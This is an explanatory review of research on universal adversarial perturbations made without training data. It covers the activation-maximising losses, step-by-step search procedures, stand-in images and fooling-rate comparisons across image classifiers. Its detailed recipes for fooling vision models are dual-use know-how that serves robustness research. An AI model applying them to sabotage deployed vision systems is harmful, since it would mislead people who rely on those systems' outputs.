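# Universal adversarial perturbations made without training data, and how they carry over between datasets, architectures and vision tasks

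## Background: one pattern for every image, and what "without data" means

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that alters a computer-vision model's output on most photographs, whatever they show. A person hardly notices the pattern. Researchers first computed such patterns from thousands of the model's training images. Since 2017 they have also made them without any of those images, sometimes from the trained network alone. They have tested these patterns on other networks, on networks trained with other datasets, and on models that outline objects or estimate distance.

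This work makes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the same method, run separately on each network, produces a working pattern for many kinds of network. The other is that a pattern computed on one network also works on another, which can fail even when the first claim holds.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A typical image classifier of the 2010s took images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, or about 150,000 numbers in all. A convolutional neural network turns these numbers into a label in stages, called layers. The first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it and sums the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, a rule known as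 ReLU. The result, called an activation, is large when the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a map of activations. The maps from all the filters are the input to the next layer, which applies its own filters in the same way. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger and more complex features, such as textures and parts of objects.

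Finally, the network computes a score for each category in its training data and labels the image with the highest-scoring category. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), by Mopuri and Garg, presented the first attack made without training images. The attack relies on the usual structure of such networks, in which convolution layers extract features and a few "fully connected" layers after them classify the image. The attacks change only the input, not the weights set during training.

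An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, though it still looks ordinary to a person. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) credit Szegedy and colleagues with finding the effect in deep networks, and they reprint its best-known picture. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but after faint structured noise is added, it labels the same photograph a gibbon with high confidence. To compute such noise, the attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel pushes the output furthest from the right answer. The noise is computed for that one photograph. It usually fails on other images, as Mopuri, Uppala and Babu point out in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018).

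### One pattern for all images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation can do for most images what earlier attacks did for one. (The paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2017, and later authors usually date the method to that year.) Write f(x) for the label that a network f gives to an image x, and δ for the perturbation, an array of the same size as the image. The goal is a δ such that

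f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x, with |δᵢ| ≤ ξ for every pixel value i.

"Most" means at least a share that the attacker sets in advance, and it refers to natural photographs in general, including those not used in the search. The symbol ξ is the perturbation limit, usually 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

A limit of 10 lets a mid-grey value of 128 change to anything between 118 and 138. That is about 4% of the scale in either direction, or just under 8% from end to end, which is how Mopuri and Garg count it. Authors who rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 10/255. The largest value in an average ImageNet picture is about 250, so the largest value in the pattern is at most one twenty-fifth of that.

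Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern by going through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, they move on to the next image. If it does not, a routine called DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would carry the image across the boundary into another label. They add that change to the pattern and cut any value beyond the limit back to the limit. They stop when the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the set, which takes several passes.

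It is not obvious that such a pattern should exist, and the authors explain it geometrically. Every image has a shortest way out of the region that belongs to its label. If these directions were unrelated, no single pattern could change the labels of many images. The authors collected the directions for a sample of images on CaffeNet, an early classifier, and found that most of them lie in a small subspace of the space of all possible images. A random direction from within the hundred main dimensions of that subspace changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random direction from the full space applied at the same strength.

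### Fooling rates, and the level that noise reaches

The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. An image that moves from a wrong label to the right one also counts as fooled, so the fooling rate is not the same as the fall in accuracy. Some authors call it the "fooling ratio" or "success rate". Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the idea to a generalized fooling rate for tasks that have no single label.

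The network on which the attacker computes the pattern is the source, and the network under test is the target. The result is a white-box rate if the two are the same and a transfer rate if they differ. "Black-box" is a common but looser term. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can observe only the target's outputs. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) also require that the attacker lack a large training set. They argue that the transfer experiments of 2016 were therefore only "semi white-box", because the attacker had the data on which all the networks were trained.

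Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- ImageNet, in the version made for the ILSVRC contest, has photographs in 1,000 categories, and nearly all published fooling rates come from its 50,000 validation images.
- Places-205 has photographs of scenes in 205 categories, with 20,500 images for validation.
- Pascal VOC has photographs with a category for every pixel, 20 kinds of object plus background, and serves for segmentation.
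- KITTI has pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras on a moving car, and serves for depth estimation.

For each of six well-known classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per category, and tested it on the validation images. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu later provided a natural baseline, a perturbation with random values between −10 and 10.

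| Network | Random noise | Universal perturbation from 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 77.8% |

The white-box rates run from about 78% to 94%. They were at most two points higher on the 10,000 images used to make each pattern, so the effect does not depend on those particular images. The noise column provides a baseline for later results. Some images presumably sit so close to a boundary between two labels that any disturbance changes the label, so a pattern with a fooling rate of 10% does no better than noise.

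### How many images the search needs

With only 500 images, fewer than one per category, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was a little over 30%, down from 78.9% with 10,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this as a strength of the method, because so few images still produced a pattern that worked on unseen ones. Mopuri and Garg, however, ran the method with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 images on three networks, found that the rate rose with every increase, and concluded that an attacker without the training set would gain little from it. With 2,000 images the rate is about 50%, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

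The method also works less well when its images come from a different dataset than the classifier's training data. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu gave it 10,000 photographs from Places-205 and tested the result on ImageNet classifiers. The fooling rate stayed fairly high on CaffeNet, at 73.1%, but dropped to 28.2% on GoogLeNet. When they replaced the photographs with random noise in the range of real pixel values, the rate on GoogLeNet was 10.6%, the same as using random noise as the perturbation. With no images at all, the search never converged.

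This need for data is more a feature of one algorithm than of data-using attacks in general. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets that gets past 60% with 64 images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 images and beat the previous best method by about 12% on average. Even 64 images may be unavailable, though, because someone who downloads a trained network often gets the weights and none of the images. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) calls access to numerous examples "a strong assumption" in practice.

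### What "data-free" covers

Without an image there is no label to change, so Mopuri and Garg instead searched for a pattern that drives the network's activations as high as possible, which is called the activation-saturation objective. Later researchers kept the term "data-free" but differ on what it permits. In *TRM UAP*, Liu (2023) describes data-free attacks as made directly from random noise, while the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues also counts a method that trains on ordinary photographs as data-free. There are several degrees of data use between these two.

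The strictest methods use only the network. They feed it the pattern alone, without an image, and adjust the pattern. Even these methods usually use some photographs to decide when to stop. Mopuri and Garg checked their progress on 1,000 held-out images. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu chose their 1,000 from a dataset unrelated to the target's, using Pascal VOC for ImageNet classifiers and Places-205 for depth models trained on KITTI. The attacker uses these photographs to choose which version of the pattern to keep, but not to guide the search.

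The attacker can also use pixel statistics. A pattern fed to the network on its own has values between −10 and 10, whereas real images have values up to 255, so the network's inputs during the search are quite unlike those during the attack. The range prior, proposed by the same authors, addresses this by adding random noise with the mean of the training images and a spread that puts 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. This requires some information about the training data, but no images from it.

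Artificial images imitate the structure of photographs as well as their range. Zhang (2021), in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, proposes jigsaws of coloured blocks as a route to a "strictly data-free" attack. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, cut their artificial images from the unfinished perturbation, after noticing that a network assigns different labels to different regions of it.

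An attacker can also extract images from the network. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu start from random pixels and adjust them until the network assigns a chosen category with high confidence. They made ten of these "class impressions" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, matching the number of real images used in 2016, and could then return to optimizing directly for changed labels. Their white-box rate averaged about 76% over the six networks, against 85% for the 2016 method with real images. They describe the approach as tapping the model's memory. The idea of working without data therefore has a limit, because trained weights are a product of the training images, and some of what was in those images can be recovered from them.

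The loosest grade allows real photographs from another dataset. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) attacked ImageNet classifiers using photographs from Pascal VOC, Places365 (scenes) and COCO (everyday scenes). Their search pushes every image towards one chosen label. On GoogLeNet, all three collections gave fooling rates of 76 to 77%, within about a point of the rate with ImageNet images, while plain white images and Gaussian noise did worse. The 2016 method, given photographs from the wrong dataset, had reached 28% on the same architecture. The importance of using photographs from the right dataset therefore depends heavily on the search's objective.

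Two "data-free" rates may therefore come from methods that had quite different amounts of help, and even the published rates for a single method can differ. The original paper on GD-UAP, the method of Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, reports white-box rates of 63.1% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on GoogLeNet, while Lee and colleagues list 90.0% and 45.9%. Small differences between methods reported in different papers deserve little weight.

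All five grades require the full source network, including its weights. This restricts outside attackers, which is why transfer to other networks matters so much. A network's owner already has the weights. *LymphNode* (2026), a proposal for controlling who can use a trained model, uses GD-UAP to lock a network the defender already holds, because the method needs no training data and the pattern only has to work on that one network.

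## The basic method: driving a network's activations up

### Why a label-changing goal fails without images

Someone who has a network's weights but none of its images can still feed it any input and calculate how each pixel affects each activation. The 2016 method makes little use of this, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start every step from a photograph and stop when enough of the photographs have changed label. Without images, an attacker can run neither the step nor the stopping test. The attacker could replace the photograph xᵢ with a blank image, but the search would then end after one change of label, and a pattern that pushes a blank image across its nearest boundary need not change the label of a photograph.

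Mopuri and colleagues ran the 2016 method on GoogLeNet with three kinds of input and compared it with their own method, GD-UAP, which tries to raise activations instead. The fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images were:

| Input during the search | Label-changing goal (2016 method) | Activation goal (GD-UAP) |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern alone | no convergence | 58.62% |
| Random noise in the range of real pixel values | 10.56% | 71.44% |
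| Training images | 78.5% | 83.54% |

When run on noise, the 2016 method thus did hardly better than a random perturbation, and Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the perturbations it finds this way do not generalize to real images. A likely reason is that the method relies on directions that many photographs share. Noise is so unlike photographs to the network that the directions that move it across a decision boundary may have little in common with those that move photographs across one.

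This failure involved one algorithm and one kind of input, and label-changing goals can work without real photographs. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu made them work with class impressions, which are images extracted from the network itself, and Zhang obtained competitive results from jigsaws of coloured blocks. Even noise can be enough for a different algorithm. Lee and colleagues list a rate of 82.6% on GoogLeNet for AT-UAP-U, a 2022 method that runs adversarial attacks on random noise. The activation goal was the first of these solutions, and it is still the only one that can run on the pattern alone.

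### The two losses

A loss is a number that a search tries to make as small as possible. In Fast Feature Fool, the 2017 method, Mopuri and Garg use

Loss = −log ( l̄₁(δ) × l̄₂(δ) × … × l̄_K(δ) ), with |δⱼ| ≤ 10 for every pixel value j.

Here δ is the pattern, which is the network's entire input during the search. K is the number of layers the attacker chooses to act on, and l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean activation at the i-th of those layers. Mopuri and Garg take the activations after the ReLU step, so the mean is never negative and its logarithm exists as long as at least one unit is active. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss makes the activations large. The formula contains no image or label, so it doesn't guarantee that a label will change. Mopuri and Garg argue that false activations at one layer make the filters at the next layer respond wrongly, and that the disturbance builds up until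 the final answer is wrong.

GD-UAP, from 2018, keeps this form but measures each layer differently:

Loss = −log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, with i running from 1 to K and the same limit on δ.

Here lᵢ(δ) is the whole array of activations at layer i, and ∏ denotes the product of the K values. The double bars with a subscript 2 denote the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the loss also equals −(log ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ + … + log ‖l_K(δ)‖₂), which is the form Lee and colleagues use in 2025.

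Unlike the mean, the norm depends on how activation is spread across a layer's units. If all four units in a layer have an activation of 2, the mean is 2 and the norm is 4. If one has an activation of 8 and the others are at zero, the mean is still 2 but the norm is 8. A small increase in any active unit lowers the loss by the same amount under the mean, but in proportion to the unit's current activation under the norm, so a search using the norm concentrates on units that already respond strongly. Neither measure pushes up a unit whose input to ReLU is well below zero, because a slight change in the pattern leaves the unit's output at zero. Liu later added a term for these units.

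Mopuri and colleagues compared the two measures on three networks, using the 2018 search procedure for both. The norm gave higher fooling rates on all three, by an average of 3.18 percentage points: 91.54% against 88.35% on CaffeNet, 77.77% against 72.68% on VGG-16, and 66.68% against 65.43% on ResNet-152. However, they used real training images as input, so the comparison does not show how much the norm helps without them.

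### Why the layers are multiplied

Both papers found in trials that multiplying the layers' values produces a stronger pattern than adding them. Suppose one pattern gives norms of 10 and 2 at two chosen layers, and another gives 6 and 6. Both pairs add up to 12, so a loss based on the sum would be the same for both. Their products are 20 and 36. With natural logarithms, the GD-UAP loss is −3.00 for the first pattern and −3.58 for the second, and the lower loss is better. Mopuri and Garg describe the product as the stronger constraint, because the loss cannot fall far unless activations rise at every layer.

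The gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, makes this more precise. Write nᵢ for the norm at layer i. For a pixel value δⱼ,

∂Loss/∂δⱼ = −[ (1/n₁) × ∂n₁/∂δⱼ + … + (1/n_K) × ∂n_K/∂δⱼ ].

Each layer's term has a weight of 1/nᵢ, so weakly activated layers get the largest weights. If two layers have norms of 10 and 2, their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and a small increase in the weaker layer's norm lowers the loss five times as much as the same increase in the stronger layer's. If the loss used the sum of the norms instead of their product, both layers would have a weight of 1, and the search would raise whichever norm was easier to raise.

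The loss depends on the percentage change in each layer's norm and does not push all layers towards the same norm. A 10% rise lowers the loss by about 0.095 at any layer, whether its norm is 2 or 2,000. This is useful because layers differ enormously in size. The first convolution layer of VGG-16 produces more than 3 million activations for each image and the last about 100,000, and a norm tends to grow with the number of values in it. A sum of the norms could therefore depend almost entirely on a few large layers. With the logarithm of the product, multiplying all of one layer's activations by a thousand only adds a constant, so the gradient stays the same.

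The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable, which is the reason both papers give for using it. If thirteen layers each have a mean activation of 0.01, the product is 10⁻²⁶, but its natural logarithm is about −60.

Neither loss has a target value. The activations can keep rising until the limit on the pixels prevents it, and a given loss does not correspond to any particular fooling rate. The attacker therefore needs another way to decide when the pattern is good enough.

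### The search, step by step

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the search changes only the pattern. Apart from some details, both methods go through these steps:

1. Fill the pattern with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed the pattern to the network on its own and record the activations at the chosen layers.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient for each of the roughly 150,000 values in the pattern.
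4. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the pattern: set any value above 10 back to 10, and any value below −10 back to −10.
6. If the pattern has filled up, with its values stuck at the limit, halve all of them.
7. At intervals, add the pattern to real photographs and measure the fooling rate. Stop when it no longer improves; otherwise go back to step 2.

Mopuri and Garg also tried starting the search on three deeper networks from a finished pattern for VGG-F, a small classifier, instead of from a random one. This raised the fooling rate by 2.3 to 2.5 points, to 58.93% on GoogLeNet, 49.47% on VGG-16 and 45.87% on VGG-19. They attribute the gain to the structure already present in the VGG-F pattern. Chance may account for some of it, since the white-box rates had standard deviations of between 0.1 and 1.7 points when Lee and colleagues ran their own,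 more elaborate method five times on each network.

For step 4, both methods use Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step for each value according to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.1. While a value's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves it by roughly the learning rate each time, so a value can go from zero to the limit of 10 in only about a hundred steps. Once a value reaches 10, clipping cancels any further upward steps.

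Halving the pattern deals with this. Values of 10, −10 and 4 become 5, −5 and 2, which preserves the pattern at half the strength and lets all three move again. Some then return to the limit, while others settle elsewhere as the rest of the pattern changes. Fast Feature Fool halves the pattern every 300 steps. Mopuri and colleagues later found this inefficient, especially late in the search, when 300 steps may be too few for the pattern to saturate again and halving interrupts useful progress.

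After every step, GD-UAP computes the share of the pattern's values that are at the limit, and it halves the pattern if that share has grown by less than 0.00001 since the previous step. For a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours, this means that fewer than two additional values have reached the limit. In practice, a program must also check that many values are already at the limit, because the share does not grow just after a halving either. Mopuri and colleagues report that this adaptive rule consistently gave better results than halving at a fixed interval. Liu and colleagues kept the rule with the same threshold, as did Lee and colleagues.

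### Which layers to act on

In a simple network such as CaffeNet, both methods act on all the convolution layers, which extract the features, but not on the fully connected layers that follow. Mopuri and colleagues found that including every layer was less effective.

GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 consist of repeated blocks of several convolution layers. A block in GoogLeNet applies filters of different sizes side by side and stacks their outputs, while a block in ResNet-152 adds its input to its output. The attacker uses the output of each block, plus any convolution layers outside the blocks. With GD-UAP, also including the layers inside the blocks gave similar fooling rates but took more computation. Both methods thus treat all depths of the network alike, though Liu later dropped the deeper layers.

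### When to stop

Fast Feature Fool stops when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks. GD-UAP uses only the fooling rate. It tests the pattern every 200 steps if the halving condition has been met, and every 400 otherwise. When the rate stops improving over a number of recent tests, it stops and returns the best pattern from those tests.

For ImageNet classifiers, GD-UAP tests its patterns on 1,000 real photographs from Pascal VOC. Mopuri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has this many unrelated pictures. The attacker does not need to know what the photographs show, only whether adding the pattern changes the network's label. GD-UAP therefore uses label changes to choose between patterns, although its loss does not include them.

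The photographs still help much less than the training images do in the 2016 method, because each test produces only one number, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points when the true rate is near 50%. The photographs are "unrelated" only in that they come from another dataset. Pascal VOC and ImageNet both contain ordinary pictures of dogs, cars and boats, so the test images resemble the eventual targets far more than noise does.

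Mopuri and colleagues kept all these settings the same for classifiers, segmentation models and depth models, and changed only the network and the test photographs. This consistency is evidence for the claim about the method, but not for the claim about a finished pattern. *Code for the paper Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) includes programs for all three tasks and finished patterns.

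### How many labels the patterns change

The first two columns of rates below are for searches that used only the pattern as input. The third is for GD-UAP with training images added to the input. All are white-box rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Mopuri and Garg did not test ResNet-152.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, pattern alone | GD-UAP with training images |
|---|---|---|---|
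| CaffeNet | 80.92% | 84.88% | 91.54% |
| VGG-F | 81.59% | 85.96% | 92.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44% | 58.62% | 83.54% |
| VGG-16 | 47.10% | 45.47% | 77.77% |
| VGG-19 | 43.62% | 40.68% | 75.51% |
| ResNet-152 | – | 29.78% | 66.68% |

Each of these rates is at least three times the rate for random noise of the same strength on the same network. The patterns change more than 80% of labels on CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have few layers, and from about 30% to 59% on the deeper networks.

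Without images, GD-UAP improves only slightly on its predecessor, Fast Feature Fool. It does better on three networks but worse on VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the average fooling rate over the five shared networks rises from 61.9% to 63.1%. GD-UAP's best-known figure, an average white-box fooling rate of 69.2% over six networks, comes from searches that also used the range prior.

The last column helps separate two reasons why these rates fall short of the 2016 method's: the lack of training images, and the activation goal or the search. On VGG-16, GD-UAP with training images reaches 77.77%, almost the same as the 2016 method's 78.3%. The activation goal itself therefore lowers the rate very little there, and nearly all of the drop to 45.47% comes from the lack of images. On ResNet-152, GD-UAP reaches only 66.68% even with training images, compared with 84.0% for the 2016 method. The goal or the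 search therefore accounts for about 17 points of the shortfall, and the lack of images for another 37.

How well the method does on a particular architecture also depends on the set-up. The very different GD-UAP rates that Lee and colleagues list come from Liu, who reimplemented the method in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and matched its settings to those of TRM-UAP, Liu's own method. The rate on AlexNet, which is nearly the same design as CaffeNet, was 85.24%, much as before, and ResNet-152 reached 45.96%. But the two VGG networks, which were among the hardest to fool in 2018, became the easiest, at 90% and 87%, while GoogLeNet dropped to 46%. Liu's version probably differed in several ways at once, including the trained copies of the networks and the inputs during the search, which makes it hard to identify the cause. The low rates for VGG in 2018 are in any case not a fixed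 property of that architecture. (Liu gives the average of the five new rates as 64.65%, but they actually average 70.88%, the figure that Lee and colleagues print.)

### Running time

Mopuri and Garg timed Fast Feature Fool against the 2016 method on a single NVIDIA TITAN X, a high-end graphics card of the time. They ran the 2016 method using its authors' own code and 10,000 training images.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | 2016 method |
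|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 54 seconds | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| VGG-F | 69 seconds | 58 minutes |
| GoogLeNet | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 3 hours 50 minutes |

Fast Feature Fool was between 50 and 108 times as fast as the 2016 method. Each of its steps takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, for a single input. The 2016 method runs DeepFool on one image after another and goes through the images several times.

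The slower 2016 method still produces the stronger pattern when it has enough images. On GoogLeNet it reaches a fooling rate of 78.9% after nearly four hours of computation, compared with 56.44% for Fast Feature Fool after two minutes. Using fewer images would save time, but with 500 images the 2016 method fools GoogLeNet less often than Fast Feature Fool, which uses none.

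## Later methods: artificial images and a choice of layers

In its strictest form, GD-UAP feeds the network only the pattern during the search, but the attack adds the pattern to photographs with far larger pixel values. Mopuri and colleagues point out that this makes the search hard, because the pattern has to disturb activations even when the photograph's signal is more than ten times as strong.

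Because the search runs on the pattern alone, it can misjudge the pattern's effect on a photograph, even at a single unit in the first layer. A convolution is a sum of products, so the photograph and the pattern each contribute a value to the unit, and the two values add. Suppose the pattern contributes 8, which gives an activation of 8 during the search. If the photograph contributes −50, the total is −42, ReLU turns it into zero, and the pattern has no effect on that unit. Now suppose the pattern contributes −8 and the photograph 50. The pattern lowers the activation from 50 to 42, but the unit was at zero during the search, so this effect did not enter the loss. The mismatch grows in deeper layers, because their inputs already differ from what a photograph would produce.

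All the main later methods therefore add the pattern to an artificial image instead of a photograph, or at least start from a pattern that looks more like a picture. Some also change which activations the search increases.

### Noise in the range of a photograph

The simplest stand-in is the range prior, Gaussian noise in the range of real pixel values. If the mean is 127.5, the middle of the scale, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 39. Mopuri and colleagues generate one sheet of noise twice the size of the network's input, cut random crops from it, and blur and rotate them for variety. The loss is the same as before, except that the network's input is now a noise image d plus the pattern:

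Loss = −Σ_d log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(d + δ)‖₂.

An attacker who has training images can use them instead of d, and Mopuri and colleagues call this the data prior. The images serve only as a background for the perturbation. The loss still contains no labels, and the attacker still optimizes only for higher activations. Comparing the two priors shows how much of the benefit of real images comes from their range alone. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the white-box rate on ImageNet.

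| Network | Rate with noise | Gain over the pattern alone | Further gain with training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 87.02% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| VGG-F | 91.81% | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 71.44% | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | 63.08% | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| VGG-19 | 64.67% | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.30% | 7.5 | 29.4 |

Mopuri and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from noise, but their six rates give an average of 11.7. Training images add another 12.1 points, so about half of the images' benefit comes from having values in the right range. The other half must come from something that noise lacks, such as edges, smooth areas and textures. On ResNet-152, this structure accounts for four-fifths of the benefit.

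### Images recovered from the network

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu obtain structured images from the network itself. To make a "class impression" of a squirrel monkey, for example, they go through these steps:

1. Fill an image with random values between 0 and 255.
2. Compute the network's score for "squirrel monkey", and change the pixels so that the score rises.
3. Along the way, rotate the image by up to 5 degrees, rescale it slightly, crop it, shift its colours and add random noise between −10 and 10.
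4. Stop when the network's confidence in the label reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%.

The score in step 2 is the category's raw score, or logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits for all categories into probabilities that add up to one. If the search raised the probability directly, it could succeed by lowering the other 999 scores, without making the image any more like a squirrel monkey. The changes in step 3 make the impression as robust as a photograph, so a small rotation or faint noise does not change its label. The random stopping level produces a mix of easy and difficult images.

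With 10,000 impressions in hand, the attacker can return to a label-changing goal. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu train a second, small network, called a generator, which turns ten random numbers into a pattern and scales the result to lie between −10 and 10. For an impression x with label c and a pattern v, the main part of the generator's loss is

−log(1 − p_c(x + v)),

where p_c is the probability of label c after the pattern is added. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 0.11. A second term rewards patterns that change the target's output in different ways. Without it, the generator might produce the same pattern for any ten numbers.

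The white-box rate on ResNet-152 was 60.72%, compared with 37.30% for GD-UAP with noise. On VGG-F the two methods were almost equal, at 92.37% and 91.81%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the images, because the goal changed as well. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate optimization for each of the 10,000 impressions. Liu notes that the amount of computation grows with the number of categories.

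Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), found a substitute that needs much less computation. The data-free version of their method, AT-UAP-U, starts from a uniform grey image with a little random noise. It picks a label at random and changes the image in ten small steps to raise the network's score for that label. The network then assigns the image the chosen label with high confidence, although the image means nothing to a person. The method makes 32 such images at a time and adjusts the universal pattern to lower the scores of their labels. A further term pushes the network's outputs for all 32 images towards each other once the pattern is added. Including this term raised the average white-box rate from 86.68% to 87.95%.

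The ten steps account for about half of this rate. When Li and colleagues used the plain grey image instead, the average over the same five networks fell to 45.1%, and with Gaussian noise of the same strength as the ten-step changes it fell to 31.8%. So when the goal is to change the label, a stand-in image works much better if it activates the features the network uses to tell categories apart, even if it doesn't look like anything recognizable.

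### Many active units, and a texture to start from

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, also aimed to raise activations but changed how the loss measures them. They assumed that a network's output becomes less certain as more of its units are active, so their method, PD-UA, is designed to activate many units rather than a few very strongly.

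PD-UA adds up a logarithm for each unit, whereas GD-UAP takes one logarithm per layer. Doubling a weak unit's activation from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore lowers the loss as much as doubling a strong unit's from 10 to 20. PD-UA also uses Monte Carlo dropout, a standard way to estimate a network's uncertainty. At each step, it runs the network ten times, switches off a random selection of units each time, and averages the results. This also keeps the search from relying on groups of units that respond to the same thing.

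The second change is that PD-UA starts from a regular texture, such as rows of circles, whereas earlier methods started from random values. Liu, Ji and colleagues chose this because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture to recognize objects. A small extra term in the loss keeps the pattern's texture close to the original, and a filter applied to each gradient emphasizes coarse structure over fine detail.

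They tested the two changes separately, without noise or any other stand-in image. "Per-unit loss" below means their loss with a random start. All figures are white-box fooling rates in percent.

| Network | GD-UAP | Texture, no search | GD-UAP with texture | Per-unit loss | PD-UA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 85.96 | 46.40 | 86.53 | 87.75 | 90.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 51.61 | 40.66 | 58.37 | 61.41 | 67.12 |
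| VGG-16 | 45.47 | 43.69 | 51.63 | 48.46 | 53.09 |
| VGG-19 | 40.68 | 43.56 | 46.83 | 41.66 | 48.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.59 | 22.96 | 63.71 | 38.87 | 65.84 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.87 | 24.12 | 50.35 | 32.87 | 53.51 |

Although the method is named after uncertainty, most of the improvement on the two ResNets comes from the texture. It raises GD-UAP's fooling rate by 28 points on ResNet-50 and 21 on ResNet-152, while the per-unit loss adds only 3 to 4. On GoogLeNet the per-unit loss matters more. Perhaps the most surprising rates are in the second column, where a texture that nobody had optimized fooled VGG-19 slightly more often than GD-UAP did, and VGG-16 almost as often. Any suitable repeating pattern can therefore achieve much of what the basic search does on these networks. The choice of texture matters a lot, however. Eight candidates gave rates between 45.8% and 65.8% on ResNet-50, and the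 pattern with seven circles per row was among the best.

Adding noise as a stand-in raised PD-UA from 53.09% to 70.69% on VGG-16 but lowered it from 53.51% to 46.39% on ResNet-152.

### Jigsaws of coloured blocks

Zhang designed artificial images with two properties of photographs that noise lacks. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and photographs contain both large shapes and fine detail. Each artificial image is a jigsaw of coloured blocks that is smooth within each block, and the number of blocks varies between images to provide a mix of coarse and fine structure. A program can draw these images during the search with very little computation.

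The method, Cosine-UAP, also has a new loss. Write k(x) for the list of 1,000 logits that the network produces for an image x. The search minimizes the cosine similarity between the logits before and after the attack:

Loss = k(x) · k(x + δ) / (‖k(x)‖ ‖k(x + δ)‖).

The cosine similarity between the logits before and after the attack is 1 when the two lists are proportional, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With only three categories, logits of (5, 1, 0) before the attack and (1, 5, 0) after it give 10/26, or about 0.38. The loss measures change relative to the network's own clean output, so it can be used with jigsaw images, which have no correct label. Unlike GD-UAP, the method uses only the final scores, not the intermediate layers.

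Zhang ran this one loss with five kinds of stand-in image, which makes for the cleanest available test of how much the images matter:

| Stand-in image | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 40.3% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Single flat colour | 39.9% | 81.3% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 76.1% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
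| Jigsaw, fixed number of blocks | 78.6% | 85.6% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Jigsaw, varying number of blocks | 87.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% | 84.1% |

Replacing Gaussian noise with varied jigsaws raised the average by 16 points, to 84.1%, and the rate on GoogLeNet by 39 points. This average is slightly above the 82.5% that the 2016 method reaches with real images on the same five architectures, but Cosine-UAP itself averages 94.2% with ImageNet training images, ten points more than with jigsaws. Even 32 training images, randomly cropped, rotated and flipped, work better than an unlimited supply of jigsaws, giving 93.5% on VGG-16.

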